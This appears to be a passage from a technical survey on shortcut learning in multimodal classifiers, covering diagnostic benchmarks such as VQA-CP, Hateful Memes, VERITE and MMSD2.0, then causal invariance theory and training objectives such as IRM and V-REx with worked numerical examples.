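MCB had won the 2016 challenge on this task, but its accuracy on yes/no questions fell from 77.9% to 41.0%. That is worse than random guessing, so the associations it had learned between a question's opening words and its answer led to wrong answers.

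These results come from models that long predate present-day vision-language models. VQA-CP also penalises even sensible use of a question's opening words. If a photograph is too blurred to show the colour of a plate, "white" is a reasonable guess when most plates are white, but VQA-CP is built so that the guess that worked in training fails at test. VQA-CP and the original split also use different questions for training and testing, so SAN's 27-point drop does not directly measure how many answers it took from the question alone. Because the reversal is so regular, a method can also score well by exploiting it, as some later methods did.

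*The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025) classifies VQA-CP as a diagnostic stress test for shortcuts. Researchers have since applied the same idea to MOSI and MOSEI, two datasets of opinion videos, by making words correlate with sentiment differently in the training and test sets.

### Minimal pairs

A re-split changes proportions across a whole dataset, whereas a minimal pair tests a single example by changing one modality just enough to flip the correct label and leaving the other unchanged. A classifier that ignores the changed modality gives both versions the same label, so it gets one of them wrong.

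In *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020), Kiela, Firooz and colleagues at Facebook AI built a set of 10,000 memes on this principle. In one of their illustrations, the caption "love the way you smell today" is harmless alone but mean on a picture of a skunk. Replacing the skunk with roses makes the meme harmless, as does changing the caption instead to "skunks have a very particular smell". They call such a replacement a benign confounder. Their annotators started with memes from public social media groups, discarded those with slurs because the text alone shows that they are hateful, and rebuilt the rest with licensed stock photographs.

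The test set has 1,000 memes, half of them hateful:

- 400 are hateful only through the combination of image and text.
- 100 are hateful through one modality alone.
- 200 are benign confounders with a replaced text.
- 200 are benign confounders with a replaced image.
- 100 are harmless memes chosen at random.

Kiela and colleagues report accuracy and AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random hateful meme above a random harmless one. Random guessing gives 50 on both measures.

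| Classifier | Accuracy (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 52.7 | 53.7 |
| Text only | 62.8 | 69.0 |
| Late fusion | 63.2 | 69.3 |
| Image and text vectors joined | 61.5 | 67.8 |
| VisualBERT, pretrained on captioned images | 69.5 | 75.4 |
| People | 84.7 | – |

Neither late fusion nor joined vectors beat text alone by more than the variation between runs. VisualBERT, whose encoder lets words and image regions interact from the start, gained almost seven points. This pattern is expected if the label depends on how the text and image fit together.

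The text-only score is still well above chance. The composition of the test set allows a text-only model to do well, although *Vilio* (2020), the report on one entry to Facebook's competition on this dataset, states that a model with only one modality cannot succeed. Suppose each of the 200 memes with a replaced image shares its text with one hateful meme in the test set. Any text-only rule would then get half of those 400 memes right. The design does not prevent it from labelling the other 600 correctly, so its maximum accuracy is 80%, not far below the human score. A stricter measure would count a pair as solved only if the classifier labels both versions correctly. Every text-only rule would score zero on pairs that share a text.

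Pairing can also introduce a new cue. *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (2020) reports that a new test set of 2,000 memes decided the competition's winners. According to the winning entry's report, *Classification of Multimodal Hate Speech* (2020), rules could almost determine the labels of some test memes, and adding these memes to the training set greatly improved the scores. Minimal pairs make such rules possible because, for example, a meme that shares its caption with a known hateful one is likely to be its benign counterpart.

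Jennifer, Tahmasbi and colleagues (2022), in *Feels Bad Man*, tested how well the competition's models carry over to memes from another source. They trained UNITER, a pretrained image-text model, on Facebook's memes with the settings from *Vilio*, then tested it on 1,751 memes with text from the "Politically Incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous image-sharing site. Its AUROC was 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, and it found only 24% of the hateful memes. When they trained UNITER on 4chan memes instead, its AUROC on held-out 4chan memes was 0.99.

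The near-chance result shows that the model's success on Facebook's minimal pairs did not transfer to the 4chan memes, but it does not establish that a shortcut was the cause. The Facebook set contains no slurs and uses stock photographs, so 4chan's words and pictures were partly new to the model. The two datasets may also define hatefulness differently. The 0.99 score is also suspicious, since trained annotators agreed with only 84.7% of the labels on Facebook's memes. An easy cue may separate the two classes in the 4chan collection. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) still describes the Facebook set as a standard benchmark, so these limits also affect how to interpret current results.

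### Unimodal baselines

The easiest test is to train a classifier on only one modality. If it matches or beats the multimodal classifiers, doing well on the benchmark does not require combining the modalities.

In one test of misinformation detection, where a classifier must decide whether an image and its caption mislead, a text-only classifier outperformed two that also used the image. In *VERITE*, Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2023) trained small classifiers on vectors from CLIP, a pretrained model with matching encoders for images and text. Their training set, CHASMA-D, combines genuine news photographs and captions with false pairs, in which a genuine photograph carries a misleading caption from a different post. They tested the classifiers on COSMOS, a set of 1,700 real-world pairs, half from credible news sources and half from the fact-checking site Snopes. The text-only classifier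 scored 72.6%, compared with 66.9% for a classifier that joined the image and text vectors end to end and 61.8% for one that combined them through attention.

Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute this partly to asymmetric misinformation, in which one modality carries the falsehood and the other merely accompanies it. An example is a false claim that dead people turned up to vote, paired with a loosely related picture. They classed 48% of a sample of 200 COSMOS pairs as asymmetric. The imbalance can also favour the image. On VMU-Twitter, a dataset with many manipulated pictures, an image-only classifier scored 83.7%, while their two multimodal classifiers scored 80.5% and 79.7%. That dataset has about 17,000 training tweets but only 410 training images, so the same picture recurs with many different texts.

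The multimodal classifiers did not simply read the caption and ignore the image. If they had learned the same rule as the text-only classifier, they would also have scored 72.6% on COSMOS. Adding the image made predictions worse on COSMOS but improved them on held-out, in-distribution data from CHASMA-D, where the attention classifier scored 94.3% and the text-only one 86.9%. One possible reason is that the classifier learned some sign of how the false pairs were assembled, which real misinformation lacks. To find out what the multimodal classifier uses, researchers need a test like Shah and colleagues' randomisation of cues, for example swapping captions between images, because a unimodal baseline cannot show this.

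Papadopoulos and colleagues responded by building VERITE, a test set of 1,000 image-caption pairs based on fact-checked articles. They excluded asymmetric cases, removed giveaway words such as "allegedly", and reworded true and false captions into the same form. They also balanced the modalities. Each genuine image appears once with its true caption and once with a false one (a "miscaptioned" pair), and nearly every true caption appears again with a related but wrong image (an "out-of-context" pair). The classifier has to tell true, miscaptioned and out-of-context pairs apart, so guessing gives about 33% accuracy.

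The best multimodal classifier reached 52.1% on VERITE, compared with 43.7% for text alone and 34.8% for the image alone with the same training data. The multimodal classifier now does best, as expected, but text alone is still clearly above chance. The balancing allows this because each false caption appears only once. A text-only rule that recognised every false caption and called everything else true would get 676 of the 1,000 pairs right, more than any classifier in the study.

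Papadopoulos and colleagues found signs of the same gap in their own check. When they tested only true against miscaptioned pairs, so that no caption appeared twice, a text-only classifier trained on CHASMA-D scored 64.8%, while its multimodal counterparts scored 64.5% and 58.4%. On true against out-of-context pairs, which share their captions, text alone scored about 50% and the best multimodal classifier scored 72.7%.

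A baseline gives one number for a whole dataset, although the balance between modalities can differ from one example to the next. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Modality Bias*, tried to label individual image-text pairs automatically as image-biased, text-biased or balanced. They combine three measures by majority vote:

- **Benefit** compares the predictions of image-only, text-only and joint models using Shapley values, a way of dividing credit among players in a game.
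- **Flow** traces how strongly the image and the text each influence the output of a large vision-language model through its attention.
- **Causal effect** blanks out parts of the input and compares how much the output changes along different paths of an assumed causal graph.

For the benefit measure, let $V$ be the number of modalities a model receives if its answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong. With image $I$ and text $T$, the credit for the image is

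$$\phi_{I} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[V(I) + V(I,T) - V(T)\big]$$

and the credit for the text is the same with $I$ and $T$ exchanged. Lin and colleagues call a pair image-biased if $\phi_I > \phi_T$. Subtracting one credit from the other gives $V(I) - V(T)$, so the joint model's answer cancels out. The measure labels a pair image-biased exactly when the image-only model is right and the text-only model is wrong. It therefore has the same limit as any unimodal baseline, since it describes which modality is sufficient and leaves open which one the joint model used.

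Three annotators judged 300 pairs from each of two misinformation datasets, and considered 75% of the Fakeddit pairs and 74% of the MMFakeBench pairs balanced. The vote agreed with them on 79.3% of the Fakeddit pairs and 83.3% of the MMFakeBench pairs, more than any single measure did, but only about four and nine points more than always answering "balanced" would have. When Lin and colleagues swapped one of the underlying detectors for another, agreement fell to as little as 68.3% on Fakeddit and 60.0% on MMFakeBench, lower than always answering "balanced".

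Human estimates of how common the problem is also differ. Papadopoulos and colleagues put roughly 45% of 300 Fakeddit samples in their asymmetric category, while Lin and colleagues' annotators considered 25% biased. The two groups used different definitions and samples, so neither figure is a firm estimate of how much of Fakeddit a classifier could solve using a single modality.

### Removing known cues

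If researchers know which cue reveals the label, they can delete it and retrain the classifier. Sarcasm detection is a clear example. A tweet such as "I love the traffic in this city so much" becomes sarcastic beside a photograph of a traffic jam, so the task seems to require both the text and the image. The MMSD dataset contains about 24,600 tweets with images. Every tweet without a special hashtag such as #sarcasm was labelled not sarcastic.

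In *MMSD2.0*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2023) found that RoBERTa, a pretrained text encoder, reached 93.97% accuracy on MMSD from the text alone, while the best earlier multimodal model in their comparison scored 87.36%. They identified two surface cues in the text. Sarcastic tweets averaged more than one hashtag and the others less than one, so the number of hashtags was a cue whatever the hashtags meant. In addition, 80.7% of distinct emoji occurred in only one of the two classes.

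Qin and colleagues' corrected dataset, MMSD2.0, has no hashtags or emoji in the text. They also had people check every tweet labelled "not sarcastic", because users can be sarcastic without adding a hashtag. RoBERTa's accuracy fell to 79.66% on MMSD2.0. The multimodal model that had scored 87.36% fell to 76.50%, so it had probably relied on the same cues. Their own CLIP-based model, which has separate classifiers for the text, the image and the interaction between them, fell only from 88.33% to 85.64%.

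Qin and colleagues changed the text and the labels together, so either change could have contributed to the drop. The number of sarcastic tweets in the test set rose from 959 to 1,037, so the re-annotation changed about 3% of the 2,409 test labels. That is too few to explain RoBERTa's 14-point loss, although corrected training labels may also have had some effect. The scores of the older multimodal models are harder to compare, because the team took the "before" figures from an earlier paper and ran the "after" experiments themselves. One image-only model's score rose from 67.8% to 72.0%, which deleting words from the text cannot explain.

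Deleting a cue can also delete legitimate evidence. The number of hashtags has no bearing on sarcasm, but a hashtag like #traffic_jam describes the situation that makes the tweet sarcastic. Some of the drop in accuracy may come from losing such content. The test also covers only cues that someone has noticed. RoBERTa still scored within half a point of the best older multimodal model on the cleaned data. The remaining text may contain genuine signs of sarcasm, other surface cues, or both.

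### Shortcuts that combine modalities

A text-only or image-only model can detect only cues that lie within one modality, but a shortcut may pair a word with an object. In the skunk example, the rule "the caption contains 'love' and the picture contains a skunk" labels the original meme and both of its benign confounders correctly, although it does not capture why the meme is mean. The minimal pairs would therefore not expose this rule either.

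Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, searched for such rules in VQA v2 automatically. Their method works as follows:

1. Reduce each training example to a list of the words in the question, the objects that a detector finds in the image, and the answer.
2. Find combinations of words and objects that often occur together with one answer, and turn each into a rule, such as "what" + "sport" + racket → "tennis".
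3. Keep rules that match at least about eight training examples and give the right answer on at least 30% of the examples they match. Discard redundant rules.
4. Collect the validation examples on which every matching rule gives the wrong answer. These 63,298 counterexamples form the test set VQA-CE.

The search produced about 1.12 million overlapping rules, and roughly 90% of them combine words with objects. The tennis rule is right on 98% of the 667 training examples it matches and on 99% of 291 validation examples. One exception is the question "What sport field is in the background?", where the image contains a racket but the answer is soccer.

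All the models in the next table were trained on the ordinary VQA v2 training set. Unlike VQA-CP, this test requires no retraining. An example is "easy" if at least one rule answers it correctly.

| Model | All | Counterexamples | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 44.1 | 11.6 | 58.6 |
| Image only | 23.7 | 1.6 | 33.6 |
| SAN | 55.6 | 26.6 | 68.5 |
| UpDown | 63.5 | 33.9 | 76.7 |
| BLOCK | 63.9 | 32.9 | 77.7 |
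| ViLBERT (pretrained on captioned images) | 67.8 | 39.2 | 80.5 |

Every multimodal model loses about 30 points on the counterexamples. BLOCK, which has a more elaborate fusion step than UpDown, scores slightly higher overall only because it gains on the easy examples, and it scores lower on the counterexamples. These questions require the image, as the low question-only score on them suggests, but using the image did not stop the models from relying on shortcuts.

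The size of the loss overstates the effect of shortcuts, because Dancette and colleagues selected examples on which simple rules fail, and such examples may be harder for other reasons, such as unusual scenes or rare answers. The errors themselves are better evidence. One rule predicts "skateboarding" when the question contains "what", "this" and "sport" and the image contains a skateboard. It matches 31 validation examples and is wrong on four. UpDown and ViLBERT gave the rule's answer on all 31, including those four, while the question-only model never gave it. One would expect this if both models had learned the combined cue, but four errors are few, and a model could reach the same wrong answer in another way.

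Dancette and colleagues also applied seven bias-reduction methods to UpDown. Six raised its accuracy on VQA-CP by 4 to 20 points. On the counterexamples, the effects ranged from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 0.5. The method with the largest gain on VQA-CP, 19 points, gained less than half a point on the counterexamples and lost ten points on the full validation set. Most of these methods target the link between question and answer, so a model can still rely on a word and an object together.

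## What causal theory predicts about robustness

Causal theory is meant to provide a more general criterion than removing one known correlation. It predicts, from an account of how the data were generated, which relations between features and label should hold when the environment changes.

### A graph with a hidden confounder

A structural causal model is a graph with an equation for each variable, which computes the variable from its direct causes and some random noise. Suppose annotators label posts as they appear in a discussion thread, while the classifier receives only the post. One possible graph is

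$$C \rightarrow Y \leftarrow H \rightarrow W \leftarrow E$$

$C$ is the content, meaning what the image and caption convey together, $Y$ is the annotators' label, and $W$ is the telltale word. $E$ is the environment, such as the website, which affects how people use the word. $H$ is the hostility of the thread. It is a hidden confounder, a variable missing from the data that influences two others. Annotators judge the same post more harshly in a hostile thread, and hostile threads contain more slang. The equations for the word and the label are

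$$W := f_W(H, E, N_W), \qquad Y := f_Y(C, H, N_Y)$$

where $N_W$ and $N_Y$ are independent noise, and the sign := means that the right-hand side produces the left.

An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. If a website bans the word, $W$ no longer depends on $H$, but the annotators' labels stay the same. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) treats distribution shift in general as a set of interventions like this one.

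The word has no arrow to the label, but it helps on the training data because it carries information about the thread. A classifier that uses both $C$ and $W$ can therefore beat one that uses only $C$, until it is applied to a new website where the equation for $W$ is different.

### The invariance principle

The probability of a label given all its direct causes stays the same under interventions on any variable except the label, because such interventions do not change the label's equation or its noise. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, prove this for linear models. They also use the principle in reverse to discover causes. Given data from several environments, they look for sets of variables whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, and keep the variables that all such sets have in common. An incomplete set of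 direct causes, or a set of indirect ones, may fail this invariance test.

In the graph above, the direct causes of $Y$ are $C$ and $H$. Because $H$ is hidden, a classifier can at best learn

$$P(Y \mid C) = \sum_h P(Y \mid C, h)\,P(h)$$

Neither factor involves the word, so this probability stays the same when people on a new website use the word differently. Adding the word as a feature replaces $P(h)$ with $P(h \mid W)$, the chance of a hostile thread given the word, which changes from one website to another.

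### Why the causal predictor is the safest choice

*Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) shows that if a set of features has the same relation to $Y$ everywhere, the best predictor that uses only those features has the smallest worst-case squared error over all test distributions that preserve the relation. Such a predictor is called minimax because it minimises the maximum error.

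Christiansen and colleagues allow for hidden confounders, and their argument is short. Let $Y$ be a number, such as a harm score, with $Y := f(X) + \xi$. Here $f$ is the causal function, and $\xi$ has mean zero and contains the noise and the influence of $H$. For any other predictor $g$ and any intervention $i$ on the features,

$$\mathbb{E}_i[(Y-g(X))^2] = \mathbb{E}_i[(f(X)-g(X))^2] + \mathbb{E}[\xi^2] + 2\,\mathbb{E}_i[\xi\,(f(X)-g(X))]$$

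If $g$ is the causal function $f$, only the middle term remains, so its error is the same under every intervention. Another predictor can do better only if the last term is negative, which requires features that correlate with $\xi$, as the word does through $H$. If a coin toss decides whether the word is inserted or deleted, the word carries no information about the thread, so the last term is zero and $g$ does no better than $f$. If even one possible test condition breaks the link between the features and $H$ in this way, the causal function is minimax.

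The guarantee depends on several conditions, and the graph shows how each can fail:

- The features must include all direct causes of the label, apart from hidden ones that do not shift. If the classifier receives only the caption, the relation between caption and label can change whenever people pair the same captions with different pictures.
- The mechanism that produces the label must stay the same. If a platform adopts a new definition of harm, $f_Y$ changes, and so does $P(Y \mid C)$.
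- The hidden confounder must not shift. If a new website has more hostile threads, $P(h)$ changes, and the same content receives a harsher label on average.
- The possible shifts must be large enough to make the surface cue useless or misleading. Otherwise a predictor that uses the cue can have a lower worst-case error.

A classifier's training data also needs to include the relevant kinds of content. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the training environments together cover every value of the causal factor. Christiansen and colleagues show that without this coverage, generalisation requires strong assumptions about the shape of $f$ outside the training range.

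Training data can disprove some of these conditions but cannot prove them. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues can test whether a relation is the same across the training environments, but not whether it will hold in a new one. They believe that nothing useful can be said about an unseen environment without an untestable assumption of this kind. Nastl and Hardt accept the theory but question how realistic its assumptions are, and they examine this on 16 tabular tasks in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024).

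### How large the shift has to be

In the earlier worked example, the stable cue is right 75% of the time in every environment. If the word is right a fraction $q$ of the time at test, a classifier that follows the word has accuracy $q$, so the stable cue is better only if $q$ is below 0.75. If a change in slang lowers $q$ from 0.85 to 0.80, switching to the stable cue lowers accuracy by five points, but if $q$ falls to 0.10, switching raises accuracy by 65 points.

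| Possible values of $q$ at test | Worst case, following the word | Worst case, following the stable cue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 80% | 75% |
| 0.60 to 0.90 | 60% | 75% |
| 0.10 to 0.90 | 10% | 75% |

No rule that combines the two cues can guarantee more than 75% in both of the last two rows. At $q = 0.6$ the word is less reliable than the stable cue, so the best rule there is to follow the stable cue, which scores 75%.

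Relying on the word can give higher accuracy on average even when it does not in the worst environment. Over many test environments, the word's average accuracy is the average of $q$, which may be 0.8 even if accuracy is very low in a few of them. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analyse a similar case in which the label affects one feature, with a strength that varies randomly between environments. If the strengths are centred on zero, the invariant predictor does at least as well on average as one trained on all features of the pooled data. If they are centred on another value, this is guaranteed only if they vary enough.

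Methods designed for shifts of limited size fall between these extremes. *Anchor regression* (2018) adds a penalty to linear regression to minimise the worst-case error over shifts up to a chosen strength. *Distributional Anchor Regression* (2021), which builds on it, notes that causal models often predict worse than alternatives when shifts are bounded. Nastl and Hardt likewise found in synthetic experiments that causal features gave the best out-of-distribution accuracy only when the shift was strong.

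The risk is misjudging the bound. Christiansen and colleagues prove that a predictor tuned to one set of interventions never has a higher worst-case error than the causal function within that set, but can have a higher one outside it. In the example, someone who expects $q$ to stay above 0.8 should predict from the word, but their error will be high if $q$ drops to 0.1.

*Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) shows that a model using only some of the stable features can have a lower worst-case error than one using all of them. It therefore proposes estimating the worst-case error for each subset of stable features and choosing the subset with the lowest error.

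### Causal and anti-causal prediction

The graph above assumes that the content produces the label, but in many tasks the label produces the input. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, give the example of handwritten digits. A person's intention to write a 7 produces the image, so a classifier that recovers the digit from the image predicts a cause from its effect. They call this anti-causal prediction.

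Predicting the label of an opinion video can be causal or anti-causal, depending on what the label records, and the files may be identical in both cases. Prediction is anti-causal if the label records what the speaker felt, because the feeling produces the facial expression, the voice and the words. It is causal if the label records what an annotator concluded from watching the video, because the expression, voice and words then produce the label.

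The causal direction determines which probability is likely to stay the same. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the mechanism turning a cause into its effect is independent of how often each cause occurs. In causal prediction, $P(Y \mid X)$ is the mechanism, so it should stay the same when the distribution of inputs changes. In anti-causal prediction, the mechanism is $P(X \mid Y)$, and $P(Y \mid X)$ changes with the frequency of the labels. Suppose 75% of angry speakers raise their voices, and 25% of the others do. If half the speakers are angry, 75% of those who raise their voices are angry. If only one in ten speakers is angry, that share falls to 25%, even though people express anger as before.

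A stable feature therefore need not cause the label. If the label is the speaker's feeling, none of the features causes it, so a classifier restricted to direct causes would have no features to use. The voice may still be a stable sign of anger. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues note that an invariant set of features can include effects of the label.

Effects are reliable predictors of their causes only as long as nothing else changes them. Tople, Sharma and Nori (2020), in *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning*, point out that predicting a disease from its symptoms may be unavoidable, but that doing so assumes nobody intervenes on the symptoms. A painkiller breaks that assumption, as does a face mask when a classifier reads emotions from faces.

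A single dataset can mix the two causal directions. In the coloured-digit task that Tople and colleagues describe, the shape of the digit determines the label, and the label determines the colour. The Hateful Memes set appears to mix them too. Annotators labelled the memes from social media based on their content, but the benign confounders were created to fit an intended label.

### Counterfactual invariance

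Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, show that the direction of causation also matters for training. They start from tests that edit an irrelevant part of the input and check whether the prediction changes. Let $Z$ be a property that should not matter, and let $X(z)$ be the input as it would have been if $Z$ had taken the value $z$, with all else the same. A classifier $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

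$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

A model might use the text of a product review to predict how many readers will vote it helpful. If the review's sentiment should not matter, changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" should leave the prediction the same.

Ordinary data contain only one version of each review, so nobody can directly check whether a classifier meets this definition. Veitch and colleagues instead derive statistical conditions that every counterfactually invariant classifier must meet. The condition that applies depends on how the data were generated.

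| Origin of the data | Condition on the predictions |
|---|---|
| The label produces the input | Independent of $Z$ among examples with the same label |
| The input produces the label, and a hidden common cause links the label to $Z$ | Independent of $Z$ over all examples |
| The input produces the label, and the selection of examples creates a purely spurious link to $Z$ | Independent of $Z$ among examples with the same label |

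In the worked example, the two cues are independent given the label, as they would be if the label produced both. Since the word usually accompanies harmful posts in training, the stable cue indicates "harmful" on 67.5% of posts with the word and 32.5% of posts without it. A classifier that uses only the stable cue ignores the word, but its predictions are still correlated with the word across all posts. A penalty that enforces independence across all posts, which is the wrong condition here, would therefore push the classifier away from the robust rule.

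In the graph with the hostile thread, content and word are instead independent over all posts, but not among posts with the same label. Among posts labelled harmful, those in hostile threads have milder content on average, because the thread contributed to the label. Requiring independence within each label would therefore penalise a classifier that uses only the content.

Veitch and colleagues tested both conditions by adding a penalty when training BERT, a pretrained text encoder. The penalty measures how much the distribution of predictions differs between values of $Z$, either over all examples or within each label. In one experiment, BERT predicted the scores of clothing reviews in which the words "the" and "a" carried an artificial mark that correlated with the score. A review's score precedes its text in the causal order, so the matching penalty is the one within each label. With this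 penalty, switching the mark changed as few as 1.4% of predicted labels, compared with 2.8% at best for the other penalty. Strong versions of the other penalty also greatly reduced accuracy on ordinary data.

They also used reviews with natural wording and swapped their positive and negative adjectives. Predicting whether a product counts as clothing is anti-causal because the product shapes the text. On this task, the mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to the swaps than using no penalty. When predicting helpful votes, where the text produces the label, an unpenalised model did worse than chance after the link between sentiment and votes reversed. The matching penalty made accuracy more stable under such shifts but reduced in-distribution accuracy somewhat.

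Meeting the condition does not prove counterfactual invariance, because the condition constrains distributions, not individual examples. A counterfactually invariant classifier is also not always minimax. For example, an enthusiastic customer may write a longer, more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. Sentiment then affects the helpfulness label through the amount of detail, so an invariant classifier has to ignore that detail even if it is useful in every environment.

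### Recovering causal variables from pixels and words

Veitch and colleagues' method requires a measurement of $Z$, but the other variables do not need to be named. Methods that select causal features need separate variables to choose from. A table of patients may provide these, with one column for age and another for blood pressure, but an image-text classifier receives pixels and words, with no column for "content". Using an encoder's output does not solve this, because each number in it may mix content with a surface cue, in which case deleting the number removes some of both.

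Causal representation learning tries to recover the underlying variables from such data. The variables are identifiable if the data determine them up to harmless changes, such as a different scale, but in general the data do not. For example, if content and cue are independent variables with the same normal distribution, rotating the plane they span gives two blends with the same joint distribution, so the data cannot show which pair is the original. Additional information, such as a second modality, can resolve the ambiguity.

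Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, study encoders trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors and mismatched ones different vectors, as in CLIP. They divide the hidden variables into content, which both modalities share exactly, style, which may differ between them, and variables that affect only one modality. They prove that ideal training recovers the content as a block, so that the encoders' outputs contain all the information about the content and nothing else. The individual content variables may remain mixed with each other. The proof makes these assumptions:

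- Each modality is a smooth, invertible function of its hidden variables, so the image or caption loses no information about them.
- The content is identical in both members of every pair, and each style variable has some chance of differing.
- All hidden variables are continuous.
- The number of content variables is known, and the encoders output exactly that many numbers.

Natural language does not fit the assumption of continuity well, since a word is either present or absent. Daunhawer and colleagues tested the theory on computer-generated scenes with captions, where content was the object's shape and position. The encoders recovered both well if their output was large enough. Phrasing was specific to the text, so the text encoder should have discarded it, but it kept enough for a classifier to recover the phrasing with 48% to 80% accuracy. When the encoders had spare capacity, they also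 kept the object's colour, a style variable.

Benhamza, Clausel and Tami (2026), in *Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing*, aim to recover each variable separately, including those specific to one modality. They drop the requirement that an image have only as many dimensions as its hidden variables, which real images never satisfy, but they restrict the causal graph. Shared variables may influence modality-specific ones but not the reverse, variables specific to different modalities may not influence each other directly, and the learned graph must be at least as sparse as the true one in certain parts. Each modality also needs another with which it shares nothing, so an image and its caption alone do not qualify if they have any content in common. On a version of the same synthetic scenes, the method's estimates explained about half the variance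 of the true variables, slightly more than those of earlier methods.

Some multimodal labels depend on more than the shared content, so even recovering that content perfectly would not be enough to predict them. In the meme about smell, the skunk appears only in the picture, so an encoder that keeps only what image and caption share would discard the detail that makes the caption insulting. Conversely, a website's name that appears both as a watermark and in the caption counts as shared content, although it may be only a surface cue.

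## Training objectives that enforce invariance across environments

When the training data come from several environments, a method can search for stable cues without specifying any causal variables. If a cue's relation to the label differs between two environments, it will probably differ again in a third. The methods below all use this idea but differ in what they hold constant.

To compare them, suppose the training posts in the worked example come in equal numbers from two websites. The telltale word points to the correct label 90% of the time on the first and 80% on the second, which averages to the 85% assumed earlier. The stable cue is right 75% of the time on both.

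### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) divides the classifier into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a final classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. With $R^e$ for the average loss in environment $e$, Arjovsky and colleagues state the problem on two levels:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

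The outer level minimises the total loss. The inner level requires $w$ to be the best classifier on these features in each environment separately. For the usual losses, this means the same feature values must imply the same label probability in every environment where they occur.

A representation that contains only the word fails this requirement. A post with the word has a 90% chance of being harmful on the first website and an 80% chance on the second, so no single $w$ is best on both. A representation that contains only the stable cue passes, because a post with the cue has a 75% chance of being harmful on both websites. An empty representation passes too, but its loss is higher, so IRM uses the stable cue.

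Solving this exactly would mean running an inner optimisation at every step of the outer one. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes $w$ at the number 1, lets $\Phi$ produce the score directly, and replaces the constraint with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2$$

The gradient is zero when scaling all the scores slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in that environment. A classifier that uses only the word gives its answers the pooled probability of 0.85, which is a score of 1.73 in log-odds. With logistic loss, its gradient is $1.73\times(0.85-0.90)=-0.087$ on the first website, where it is underconfident, and $+0.087$ on the second, where it is overconfident. A classifier that uses only the stable cue has a gradient of $1.10\times(0.75-0.75)=0$ on both.

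These gradients are small, so $\lambda$ has to be large. The best ERM classifier, which uses both cues, has a total loss of 0.71 over the two websites and a total squared gradient of 0.0067. The classifier that uses only the stable cue has a loss of 1.12 and no penalty, so it gives the lower objective only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 62.

Arjovsky and colleagues supply a short program for IRMv1. Each pass through its training loop does the following:

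1. In each environment, multiply the scores by a dummy weight $w=1$ and compute the loss on every example.
2. Split the examples into two random halves, compute the gradient of each half's loss with respect to $w$, and multiply the two gradients. Squaring a single noisy gradient would overstate the penalty, whereas the product of two independent estimates is correct on average.
3. Add up the losses and the weighted penalties over all environments.
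4. Update $\Phi$ and leave $w$ at 1.

### The Colored MNIST experiment

Arjovsky and colleagues demonstrated IRM on Colored MNIST, the coloured-digit task introduced earlier. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and the digits 5 to 9 the other, then flipped a random quarter of the labels, so a classifier that uses only shape can reach at most 75% accuracy. Colour predicts the label better than shape in both training environments but usually predicts the wrong label at test. IRM received the environment of each image but no indication that colour was the unstable feature.

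| Training | Accuracy in training (%) | Accuracy at test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible invariant classifier | 75 | 75 |

IRM's accuracy came within about six percentage points of that of a network given no colour information, but it is less clear how much of this a practitioner could reproduce. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the original experiment set the ERM network's hyperparameters arbitrarily but chose IRM's by a search that included accuracy on the test environment. One of those hyperparameters was $\lambda$, which stayed at 1 for the first 50 to 250 steps and then jumped to a value between a hundred and a million.

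Kamath and colleagues reran the task with squared loss and 100 random settings for each method. IRMv1 still had a much lower test loss than ERM. But when they chose the settings using only the training environments, the selected IRMv1 network did worse at test than a model that always outputs zero. The penalty can remove a shortcut, but in this test the training environments alone were not enough to tune it.

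### Equalising the risks

*Risk* is another word for average loss. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) proposes to make the risks in the training environments equal. Its simpler version, V-REx, penalises their variance:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_e R_e(\theta)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(\theta),\dots,R_m(\theta)\big)$$

$\theta$ denotes the weights of the whole network and $m$ the number of environments. If we use error rates as the risks in the example, the word rule has risks of 10% and 20%, which add up to 0.30 and have a variance of 0.0025. The stable cue has a risk of 25% on both websites, so its sum is 0.50 and its variance is zero. The V-REx objective is therefore lower for the stable cue when $\beta$ exceeds 80.

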